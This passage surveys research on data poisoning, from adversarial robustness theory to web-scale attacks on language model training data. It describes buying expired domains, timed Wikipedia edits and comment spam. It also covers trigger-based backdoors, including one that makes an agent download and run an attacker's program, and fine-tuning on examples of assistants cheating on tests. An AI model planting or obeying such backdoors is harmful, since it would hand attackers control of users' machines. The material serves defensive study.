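If n records are enough against the oblivious attacker, the test needs about n^(4/3) against the adaptive one. It then needs as many records as estimating the mean, so it loses its usual advantage. But with α = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, both formulas give 10,000.

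The simplest test shows what the adaptive attacker gains. It computes the sample mean and checks whether its squared length is larger than chance would explain. With a million records, each of the sample mean's 10,000 coordinates is off by about 0.001, so its length is about 0.1 even if the true mean is zero. A true shift of 0.01 would raise the squared length from 0.0100 to 0.0101 on average.

An attacker who sees the sample knows which way this random error points. A record of length 100 is ordinary in 10,000 dimensions, and five false ones pointing the same way as the error lengthen it from 0.1 to 0.1005. The squared length is then about 0.0101, just as if the mean had really shifted. An attacker who picks a direction in advance will almost certainly pick one nearly perpendicular to the error, and needs about 100 such records for the same effect. Better tests resist both attackers, but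 seeing the error still helps an attacker.

Canonne and colleagues show that the adaptive attacker's formula also holds for attackers who can only add records, so this advantage doesn't come from deleting honest ones. But the analyst may be unable to benefit from facing the weaker, oblivious attacker, because the test that achieves the oblivious formula includes a filtering step with no known fast algorithm. They also give evidence that every fast test needs as many records against an oblivious attacker as against an adaptive one. They proved this for low-degree algorithms, a large class that includes many standard fast methods.

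### Why a random subsample is enough

Blanc and Valiant first posted their proof of the general equivalence in 2024. It covers every cost function of finite degree. The degree, K, is the largest number of values an attacker can give any one record, including its original value. K is 2 for deletion, because the attacker either keeps or removes each record, and it is also 2 for changes to yes-or-no labels. For strong contamination, K is the number of possible records.

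Take any method that uses n records and any test of its output. The analyst collects m records, lets the adaptive attacker corrupt them, and runs the method on a random n. The attacker's best chance of making the test come out yes is then within δ of the oblivious attacker's best chance against the original method, if m is of order

n⁴(ln K)²/δ⁴.

The test can check whether the estimate differs from the true value by more than some bound, so a guarantee against the oblivious attacker carries over, and the probability of failure rises by at most δ. The corrupted fraction does not appear in the formula.

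Some adaptive attacks, seen through the subsample, don't look like any oblivious attack, which rules out the obvious way to prove this. Suppose the records are tosses of a fair coin and the attacker can change half of them. An adaptive attacker can make every toss match whichever side is already more common. An analyst who then draws two of the tosses gets two heads half the time and two tails half the time, but never one of each. Independent draws from a single distribution can't produce this pattern.

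However, an attacker can produce it without seeing the sample, by secretly flipping a coin and then committing to "always heads" or "always tails". Blanc and Valiant prove that, in the subsample, any adaptive attack looks nearly the same as one by an oblivious attacker who picks a strategy at random. The random choice doesn't help the attacker, because an average over strategies cannot beat the best one.

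To split an adaptive attack into such strategies, they imagine revealing k random records of the corrupted sample and treat each possible result as a separate strategy. In the coin example, one record is enough, since it shows whether the others are heads or tails. In general, when k is of order n²(ln K)/δ², n records chosen at random from the rest are nearly independent of one another. This follows from a strengthened version of the pinning lemma, which statistical physicists and computer scientists had discovered separately.

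Each strategy must also stay within the budget. It could exceed the budget if the revealed records contained much information about the honest versions of the others, because the honest data would then no longer look like draws from D. But given a record's honest version, its corrupted version has at most K possible values. The k revealed records therefore contain at most k ln K units of information about the other honest records, which is very little per record if m is large. The resulting error over the whole subsample is about n√(k(ln K)/m). To keep it below δ, m must be of order n²k(ln K)/δ², and substituting the value of k gives the formula above.

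### What subsampling costs

For a method that uses a subsample of 1,000 records, with K = 2 and δ = 0.1, the formula gives a required dataset of about 5 × 10¹⁵ records, leaving out the constant. If each record holds 100 32-bit numbers that the attacker can change to anything, the requirement rises to 5 × 10²². With K = 2, a dataset of a million records is enough for a subsample of only three, and a billion is enough for 21.

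These are upper bounds, and subsampling may work with far less data. The gap in mean testing shows only that the sample must sometimes grow to n^(4/3). Blanc and Valiant give another example where it must grow to about n².

In that example, an analyst wants to know roughly how many machines are sending requests to a server, where each request is equally likely to come from any of them. Among 3,000 requests, there are four or five pairs from the same machine if there are a million machines, and usually none if there are 100 million. An oblivious attacker who deletes half of the distribution can't hide this difference, because removing some machines only makes repeats more common. An adaptive attacker can delete the repeats. Out of 200,000 requests from a million machines, about 36,000 share a machine with another request, well within a budget of one half. The remaining requests all come from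 different machines, as they might if there were 100 million.

The analyst needs about as many requests as there are machines, rather than the square root of that number, to make this attack impossible. Suppose the analyst collects nine million requests, or nine per machine on average. After the attacker deletes half of them, a random sample of 3,000 from the rest still contains three or four pairs on average.

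The formula also requires a lot of data for high reliability. The sample size of a typical learning method grows with the logarithm of 1/δ, but here it grows with 1/δ⁴, so a failure chance ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as much data. In their 2025 comparison of malicious and nasty noise, Blanc and colleagues reduced this growth to log(1/δ) for learning rules from labelled examples. Their procedure replaces the usual remedy, which trains on several separate parts of the data and picks the best result using a part held back for checking. That remedy can fail here because an attacker who reads everything can coordinate the corruption across the parts.

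The nasty opponent has two advantages, knowledge of the data and the ability to delete examples, and the equivalence theorem covers only the first. If a learner must cope with every distribution of examples, deletion doesn't matter much, since it only turns one distribution into another. If the distribution is fixed, then under a standard cryptographic assumption, the amount of malicious noise that fast learners can tolerate may be larger than the amount of nasty noise by any factor. In the proof, the labels encode a secret key. A malicious opponent can contradict a label, which shows the learner that the label is unreliable, but a nasty opponent can replace it without the learner noticing.

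An analyst estimating a mean does not need the conversion. The filter already has a guarantee against an attacker who sees everything, and it needs only about d/ε² records. The theorem is more useful for a problem where the only known guarantee is against an oblivious attacker, because it shows that an adaptive attacker cannot make the problem hopeless.

### A gap that no amount of data closes

If K is infinite, the formula gives no finite sample size. *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* (Lechner, Bie and Kamath, 2025) showed that the equivalence can then fail completely. The learner in that paper must estimate a whole distribution, in total variation distance, while an attacker adds points.

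Each possible distribution spreads part of its probability evenly over a finite set of numbers, puts a small part on a record that identifies the set, and puts the rest on one uninformative point. Without an attacker, the learner only has to wait for the record that identifies the set.

Suppose the true set B is enormous. An adaptive attacker reads the sample, picks a much smaller set B′ that contains every number in the sample, and adds records that name B′. The sample now has records naming each set, and its numbers fit both. It could equally have come from B′, with an attacker who added the records naming B. An oblivious attacker has to choose B′ before seeing the sample, so the numbers drawn from B would almost certainly fall outside B′ and show that it is not the true set.

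With enough data, the learner would detect that numbers from the smaller set repeat, but for any given sample size, the sets can be made large enough to avoid repeats. Naming records are also much rarer than numbers from the set, so the attacker needs only a tiny budget, and the learner's error can exceed that budget by any factor.

Lechner and colleagues point out that their result does not contradict Blanc and Valiant's, in which the sample size grows with the logarithm of the number of possible records. The new result shows that some such growth is unavoidable. For an attacker who can only delete records, K is 2 even on an infinite domain, so the theorem rules out such a gap. Consistent with this, Ben-David and co-authors had shown in 2023 that even an oblivious attacker who deletes records can make a learnable class of distributions unlearnable.

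Data on a computer can take only a finite number of values, so ln K is at most proportional to the number of bits in a record. The infinite gap therefore can't occur in practice, though a very large finite one might. Lechner and colleagues call their own problem "somewhat contrived".

### Does it help to keep the data secret?

Blanc and Valiant conclude from their theorem that keeping data private adds little robustness. In *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* (2020), Deng, Garg and colleagues had reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They studied the Lasso, a method that selects the few features relevant to an outcome, such as the genes related to a disease. The attacker adds false records to make the Lasso select an irrelevant feature.

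In any sample, some irrelevant features happen to be correlated with the outcome, and a few false records can be enough to get the most correlated one selected. An attacker who sees the data can find that feature, but one who knows only the distribution has to guess. In a simulation with 300 records and 500,000 features, the guessing attacker needed significantly more false records on average. On two sets of gene data, even an attacker who saw half of the records could not identify the most vulnerable feature, but on images of handwritten digits, which are less noisy, the number of false records needed fell faster as the attacker saw more.

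Blanc, Lange and colleagues replied that the Lasso would withstand the better-informed attacker if it ran on a random subsample. This follows from their theorem, but the analyst would need a much larger sample to draw from. One of the gene data sets covers 187 patients with 19,993 genes each. At 32 bits per gene and δ = 0.1, Blanc and Valiant's general formula gives a sample size of about 2 × 10²⁴ patients. The true requirement may be far lower, but a hospital with 187 patients can't assume that it has enough. The theorem covers only analysts who can collect more data, so hiding the data from the attacker can still help a lot when data are scarce.

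The theorem also assumes that the oblivious attacker knows the honest distribution exactly. Keeping a data set private may hide the distribution too, a benefit the equivalence doesn't measure. In the focused attack on SpamBayes, for example, the damage depended on how many words of one future message the attacker could guess.

Canonne and colleagues mention secrecy as a possible partial defence against poisoning, but in their own problem it appears to help only an analyst with unlimited computing time. Subsampling also relies on a small secret, the choice of records to draw. The analyst can make this choice after the attack and redo it if it leaks, so it satisfies Kerckhoffs' principle much better than a hidden data set does.

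Seeing the sample helps the attacker very little in the simplest testing problem, where an analyst has to decide which of two known distributions produced the data. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog, 2026) shows that, up to a constant factor, the analyst needs no more data against an adaptive attacker with budget ε than against an oblivious one with budget 1.01ε. The same holds for any other fixed margin, with a different constant. This problem lacks the unknown direction that made mean testing so vulnerable.

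For some pairs of distributions, however, raising the budget ε by a vanishingly small proportion multiplies the required sample size by a power of itself. If the analyst sets up the standard robust test for a budget slightly below the real one, its two error probabilities can add up to nearly 1, which is about as bad as guessing. For such pairs, an analyst can lose more by slightly underestimating the attacker's share of the data than by letting the attacker see the data before corrupting it.

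## 2023 to 2026: Training data from the web, and how to measure the attacker's budget

Every guarantee described so far takes the corrupted fraction as given. The builder of a language model has to estimate it, because most of the training text comes from strangers. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous amount of text, mostly from the public web, where anyone can publish. In post-training, developers train it further on a smaller set of chosen examples so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. Outsiders rarely have access to these examples.

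### Buying part of a dataset

Hundreds of papers had assumed that an attacker could change the training data, and had studied the resulting damage. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, asked whether an outsider could do it, and at what price. They studied ten image datasets, three labelled with the names of the people shown and seven with captions. The publishers distribute lists of web addresses instead of the images, to avoid storage costs and problems with privacy and copyright. Users download the images themselves, often years later. By then some of the domains have expired, and anyone who buys one can choose the images its addresses return.

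This attacker needs little skill and no inside knowledge, since the lists are public. They can replace images on the domains they buy, but they can't change a caption or add an address to the list. At the prices of the time, $1,000 bought at least the following shares:

| Dataset | Released | Images on expired domains | Share for $1,000 | Images for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% | 0.01% | 232,000 |
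| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 0.55% | 0.02% | 453,000 |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 0.37% | 0.02% | 254,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | 0.10% | 747,000 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | 0.05% | 204,000 |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 1.19% | 0.12% | 14,000 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 1.04% | 0.08% | 2,600 |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 3.70% | 0.17% | 4,400 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 610 |
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 190 |

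The last column multiplies the share by the size of the dataset. An attacker could buy 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M for $60. With equal budgets, an attacker could buy a share of FaceScrub about 60 times as large as the share of LAION-2B-en, but almost 400 times as many images in LAION-2B-en. Which comparison matters depends on whether an attack needs a certain share of the data or a certain number of examples.

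To see what such an attacker could achieve, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, 0.00025% of the total, and trained a model on it to match images with captions. Attacks meant to give one particular image a wrong label succeeded 60% of the time, and those meant to make a safety filter reject a particular image as obscene succeeded more than 90% of the time.

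They found no sign that anyone had carried out the attack. The maintainers of six datasets have since published a cryptographic hash of every image, a short fingerprint that changes if the image does, so that users can discard anything altered. This stops the attack but also discards many harmless images, because websites resize and re-encode their pictures. Of the 3.3 million images in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million still matched their original hash.

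An attacker who targets Wikipedia has to time the edits, because editors undo most vandalism within minutes and training datasets use copies of the site made twice a month, not the live site. Wikipedia copies its articles in a predictable order, so Carlini and colleagues could predict when a given article would be copied, usually to within half an hour. Allowing for timing errors and for edits that volunteers would undo before the copy was made, they estimated that a well-timed attacker could get false text into 6.5% of the English articles. They didn't expect anyone to reach this figure in practice, because Wikipedia limits and blocks accounts that make many edits. Still, this attacker needs to control a page for only about an hour, whereas one who buys domains has to keep them until somebody downloads the data.

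### Comments that reach the training data

Only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open pretraining dataset, come from Wikipedia, while 97% come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) therefore studies an attacker who posts comments on other people's websites, as propaganda campaigns do with networks of automated accounts.

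This attacker can't choose which pages end up in a dataset and has no access to the developer's data, code or model, but can run the filtering programs that some developers publish. Graf and colleagues consider an attacker who wants either to reach the model's users with a claim, such as that one brand is better than another, or to degrade the model itself, for example by making it answer certain questions with nonsense.

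A comment has to pass several obstacles before it reaches a model. Graf and colleagues looked for comment sections on 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found them on 3.4%. To avoid harming real sites, they put their test comments into downloaded copies of the pages. The program that extracts plain text from a page kept 71.9% of them. The filters that Dolma 3 uses to remove junk, foreign-language text and poor writing then kept 5.5% of what was left. The chance that a comment gets through from a randomly chosen page is therefore

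0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

Graf and colleagues point out that this is more than Wikipedia's share, but the comparison assumes the attacker tries every page in the archive. A smaller campaign might only need a fixed number of surviving documents. To get 250, a number explained below, the attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages. Most of those attempts would fail because the page has no comment section. The attacker can check for one in advance, so by the same estimates about 6,300 pages with comments would be enough.

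Other details make the attack harder than this suggests. Only 23% of the pages with comment sections accept comments from people without an account, and some sites have defences against automated posting that a saved copy of the page doesn't show. The estimate also starts from pages that Common Crawl had already collected, so a real attacker would waste some comments on pages that nobody collects.

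The same analysis rules out an attacker who buys advertisements. Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots in the archive, because browsers fetch the advertisement only after the page has loaded. Even an advertisement seen by millions of people would therefore add no text to this kind of dataset.

Some developers have a language model rewrite web text in better prose before they train on it. Graf and colleagues tested whether poison survives the rewriting. Claims that one brand is better than another survived in 65% of documents, but random characters meant to teach the model to produce gibberish survived in only 1.2%. Rewriting therefore protects fairly well against this gibberish attack but poorly against propaganda.

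They then trained models with between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters on data containing known amounts of propaganda for one of two rivals, such as Boeing and Airbus. To measure the effect, they compared the probability of a sentence favouring the attacker's choice with that of the same sentence with the names swapped. The models preferred the attacker's version in these shares of cases:

| Model | Stage | No poison | 0.001% of tokens | 0.01% | 0.1% |
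|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | After pretraining | 55.3% | 58.3% | 64.8% | 73.9% |
| 65 million | After post-training | 56.5% | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% |
| 1.3 billion | After pretraining | 52.5% | 63.7% | 71.2% | 71.5% |
| 1.3 billion | After post-training | 51.3% | 53.6% | 54.6% | 54.0% |

Under the formula ε‖v‖, a hundred times as much poison does a hundred times the damage to a mean. But in the larger model here, the same increase in poison raised the effect after pretraining from 11 percentage points to 19. Clean post-training removed most of the effect, especially in the larger models, which kept less than 15% of it. These figures are shifts in probability between prepared sentences, so they don't measure how often a user would read the attacker's claim.

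### A number of documents instead of a percentage

Developers usually give larger models more training text, and a common rule is 20 tokens per parameter. A model with 13 billion parameters then gets 260 billion tokens, and an attacker who controls 0.1% of them has to supply 260 million tokens. Anthropic calls the assumption that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data unrealistic, because such volumes of poisoned text would probably never exist.

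In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) fixed the number of poisoned documents instead. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, following the rule of 20 training tokens per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data at random. The attacker's goal was a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise.

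The researchers detected gibberish by its perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is, and counted an increase of 50 after the trigger as a success. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 in models of every size, while 100 documents were not enough for any of them. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. An attacker who controlled a fixed 0.1% of the training text would have supplied about 7,000 documents of the same length for the smallest model and 155,000 for the largest.

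Larger models also learn from fewer examples, so their size might have made up for the extra clean text. To check, Souly and colleagues trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount of text, and the number of poisoned documents still determined the result. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned a finished model (trained it further on a small dataset) to comply with harmful requests that contain a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the success rate for a given number of poisoned ones.

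The number of documents needed stays at 250 as models grow, which makes larger models easier to attack, since every additional website in the training data gives an outsider another place to put them. But this result covers only a simple behaviour, producing gibberish, in models that have not yet been post-trained. Souly and colleagues found that their pretraining backdoors did not survive post-training.

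### The share among triggered documents

A small model shows how the number can matter more than the percentage. It is only an illustration, since a neural network doesn't calculate like this. Suppose an attacker adds k poisoned documents, all containing the trigger, to N clean ones, and a share p of the clean documents also contain it. If the model learns what follows the trigger from the documents that contain it, what matters is the poisoned share of those documents:

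k / (k + pN).

If no clean document contains the trigger, p is 0 and the attacker's share of the triggered documents is 1, however large N is. Suppose instead that k = 250 and one clean document in a million contains the trigger. With a billion clean documents, 1,000 contain it, and the attacker's share is 250/1,250 = 0.2. With ten billion, the share falls to about 0.02. To keep the share at one half, the attacker would need k = pN, which is again a fixed percentage of the data.

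For the plain mean, p = 1 because every clean record counts towards the one number the analyst wants. The attacker's share is therefore k/(k+N), the ordinary corrupted fraction. A language model gives different answers to different prompts, so an attacker who cares about only a few prompts competes only with the clean documents relevant to them. The attackers of SpamBayes benefited from the same effect when they filled their emails with rare words.

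The formula explains why N can drop out, but not why 250 documents succeed and 100 fail, since it gives a share of 1 even for a single document. A network also needs enough repetition to learn the association. In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues found that poison was less effective when packed densely into a few training steps. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive steps that contain some poison.

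Some attacks seem to depend on the percentage of poisoned examples. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes a fine-tuning attack that makes a model respond more favorably to a chosen subject, such as Catholicism. Training on 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as training on 4,000 and 6,000, and both mixes are 40% poisoned. The results would also match if 2,000 poisoned examples were already more than enough, so a test that fixed the number of poisoned examples and varied the percentage would be stronger evidence.

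Neither measure accounts for how much each example contributes. Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *PoisonForge*, added ten poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones and fine-tuned twelve models with between 2 and 32 billion parameters. The goal was to make a model mention a chosen name, place, animal or year whenever it wrote a poem or story. Eleven of the twelve models, each in its most vulnerable configuration, did so in more than 70% of cases, but the average over all configurations was 39%. Mentioning the word five times per example instead of once roughly doubled the success rate, while model size made no consistent difference. An attacker's budget therefore also depends on how much each example contributes, as represented by ‖v‖ in ε‖v‖.

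As we can see from the small model, the benchmark also favours the attacker, because none of the 1,000 clean examples came from the writing tasks under attack. All the training examples for those tasks were therefore poisoned. If a dataset also contained honest poems and stories, the attacker might need far more than ten poisoned ones.

### A command planted in an agent

Poisoning could do more harm than gibberish when a model acts as an agent, which carries out tasks by running commands on a computer. Researchers from Berkeley, the University of Illinois, Anthropic and elsewhere tested whether poisoned pretraining data could make an agent run a command for the attacker (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*). Their attacker can only add documents to the pretraining data, up to 0.1% of the tokens, and doesn't know the model's design, the other data or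 the details of post-training. The attacker wants the agent to download a program from the attacker's site and run it when a trigger appears, which would give the attacker control of the user's machine.

Hu and colleagues trained models of the Qwen3 design from scratch, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens of web text. They then used clean post-training to turn each model into an agent. One trigger was a string of rare characters, which the attacker would have to place somewhere the agent reads. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which could appear in the user's own request.

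The best-known result is a success rate of 92.7% for the largest model with the file-path trigger. Hu and colleagues drew 32 responses to each prompt and counted the prompt as a success if at least one contained the attacker's command. By itself, this figure is consistent with very different rates for single responses. If all prompts were equally susceptible, a single-response rate of about 8% would produce it, because 1 − 0.92³² is about 0.93. If some prompts always produced the command and others never did, the single-response rate would also be 92.7%.

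Hu and colleagues chose the measure because a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. The measure is reasonable when the attacker wants to get into a company's network through any of its machines. The rate for single responses is more useful to a user who wants to know the risk of the next request.

On the same measure, success after post-training rose with the size of the model:

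| Parameters | File path as trigger | Rare characters as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

All three models saw the same amount of text, unlike those in the experiments of Souly and colleagues, so the difference comes from size alone. Post-training barely weakened the backdoor with the file-path trigger in the largest model. The attack succeeded 92.0% of the time after the first of three post-training stages and 92.7% after the last. Models trained without poison never produced the command. The poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of responses to prompts without a trigger and scored as well as the unpoisoned ones on ability tests, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the attack.

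These results took far more than 250 poisoned documents. At the average document length Hu and colleagues used, 0.1% of the data is about 500,000 documents. They tested smaller amounts only on the largest model with the rare characters, training one model for each amount. Success fell from 20.0% with the full amount to 0.8% with a tenth of it, and was 1.4% with 2,500 documents. The 20.0% comes from one run, while the 10.5% in the table is an average over three. Hu and colleagues attribute the rise from 0.8% to 1.4% to chance, since 1.4% is only 14 of about 1,000 test prompts.

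The backdoor therefore barely survived at 2,500 documents, and nobody has shown that the number needed for this goal stays constant as the data grow. The simple arithmetic model from the previous pages also fails to predict which trigger works better. Clean text almost never contains the rare characters, so the attacker's share of documents containing the trigger should be at least as high for rare characters as for file paths, yet the file paths were far more effective.

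In the propaganda study, clean post-training removed more of the poison from larger models, while here the larger models retained more. The two studies differ in the attacker's goal, the measure of success and the range of model sizes, so they don't directly contradict each other. Still, a developer can't assume that scale or post-training will remove whatever poison the web contains. Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's commands before they run, since this attacker can succeed only through a command, whatever the trigger.

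### When clean data strengthen the poison

In all these experiments, clean data either weaken the poison or make no difference. But Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases where clean data strengthen it. They named the effect after the belief that dilution makes a remedy stronger.

In one experiment, Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters on examples in which an assistant cheats to pass a test, under an instruction that makes passing the test the assistant's only goal. Clean examples showed honest answers to similar tasks under an ordinary instruction. They then asked the model unrelated questions and had another model judge how many answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or contrary to what people want from an assistant.

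A model trained on poisoned examples alone gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of questions asked under the special instruction, compared with 4.3% before training. When only 20% of the examples were poisoned, the figure rose to 15.7%. Under the ordinary instruction, it stayed at 4.5%. Every training set contained 970 examples, so the second model had seen about 194 poisoned examples instead of 970. The attack did more damage with a fifth of the poison. (Clarke and colleagues report the highest rate each run reached during training, which makes all the figures under the special instruction somewhat larger.)

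In another experiment, Clarke and colleagues kept the poisoned data fixed and added clean data. They told a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They then trained a second copy of the original model on 5,000 of these lists, which contain no German, and it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 clean lists, which the original model had written for other users, the copy answered 72% of questions from Michael in German and none from anyone else. Training for longer on the 5,000 lists alone had no such effect, and training on twenty times as many poisoned lists without clean ones produced German in at most 4% of answers.

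The effect also occurs outside language models. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned a small network on images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner, all labelled 7, and on unmarked, correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. They then tested it on patched images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. With 500 poisoned images, the network classified 9.8% of these as 7. Adding 9,000 unmarked, correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 to the training data raised this to 60.5%.

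The choice of digits may explain this. In the poisoned data, every image of a 0 to 4 has both the patch and the label 7, so the network can fit the labels from the digit's shape alone. Once clean 0s to 4s with correct labels are added, only the patch distinguishes the ones labelled 7. Adding the same number of clean 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead still lets the network ignore the patch, and it lowered the rate to 6.2%.

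### Dividing the credit between task and trigger

Clarke and colleagues put this explanation into a regression model. Call the unwanted behaviour the trait, and let its size in the poisoned examples be 1. The learner divides it into a part b that it credits to the task, such as continuing lists of numbers, and a part t that it credits to the trigger, such as the name Michael. With n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples, it chooses b and t to minimise

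n_p(1 − b − t)² + q·n_c·b² + a·b² + c·t².

The first term is the error on poisoned examples, which contain both the task and the trigger. The second is the error on clean examples, which contain the task without the trait. Here q measures how similar their task is to the one in the poisoned examples, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The last two terms are penalties that keep the learner close to the original model. Clarke and colleagues assume that the network represents the task much more strongly than a name, so that linking the trait to the task incurs only a small penalty and a is much smaller than c.

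At the minimum, the slopes for b and t are both zero. If r = 1 − b − t is the part of the trait left unexplained, this means

(a + q·n_c)·b = n_p·r and c·t = n_p·r.

The learner therefore gives more credit to whichever explanation costs less, and every similar clean example raises the cost of blaming the task. Solving for t gives

t = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)).

With 5,000 poisoned examples, q = 1, and the values a = 50 and c = 1,500 that Clarke and colleagues chose for illustration, the credit divides as follows:

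| Clean examples | Credited to the trigger, t | Credited to the task, b | Total, b + t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.89 |
| 10,000 | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| 100,000 | 0.76 | 0.01 | 0.77 |

An ordinary question from Michael contains the trigger but not the task, so the model's answer shows only t. Clean data can't raise t above 1/(1 + c/n_p), which is 0.77 here but only 0.14 with 250 poisoned examples. The attacker therefore still needs some minimum amount of poison. Unrelated clean data (q = 0) leave t at 0.03. This agrees with the German experiment, where replacing the clean lists with general instructions reduced the rate to 0%.

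A plain average of fixed points can't behave like this. With k false points and N clean ones, the displacement ε‖v‖ is

k‖v‖ / (k + N),

which falls whenever N rises. The false income that moved the mean of ten by 50 would move the mean of a hundred by only 5. Each false point pulls in a fixed direction, and a clean point can only reduce its weight. In the regression, clean examples also change what the learner concludes from the poisoned ones.

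The last column gives the poison's total effect on prompts that contain both the task and the trigger. This total falls from 0.99 to 0.77 with dilution, as an average would. But the attacker in these experiments wants the trait to appear in ordinary conversation, where the effect grows from 0.03 to 0.76. Clean data can therefore help or hurt the attacker, depending on which prompts the attacker cares about.

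Measurements inside the network support the explanation. Clarke and colleagues found that an instruction to answer in German shifts the model's internal values by 736 units. They then measured how far training had moved two copies of the model in the same direction. The copy trained only on poisoned lists had moved 100 units for questions from Michael and 51 for questions from others, too little to change its answers. The copy trained on the mixture had moved 600 units for Michael's questions and very little for anyone else's.

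The regression model predicts that poison alone never teaches the trigger, but a different language model learned to answer Michael in German from 50,000 poisoned lists without any clean ones. The effect in the German experiment also disappeared with a simpler training method, which the equation doesn't represent. Apart from the digits, the experiments cover only fine-tuning of two small language models, so it isn't known whether the effect occurs in pretraining.

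A defender who tests a suspicious dataset by training on it alone could find nothing wrong, then create the backdoor by mixing it with good data. The attacker would need to know, or guess, that the defender has similar clean examples, which is easy when the task is common. In the German experiment, Clarke and colleagues removed the trigger by deleting the names from all examples, clean and poisoned. The rate of German answers fell to 0% in all nine versions they tried, including some where it had been above 90%. They suggest removing features that identify where data came from, such as unusual templates, before combining sources, but they have not tested this as a defence.
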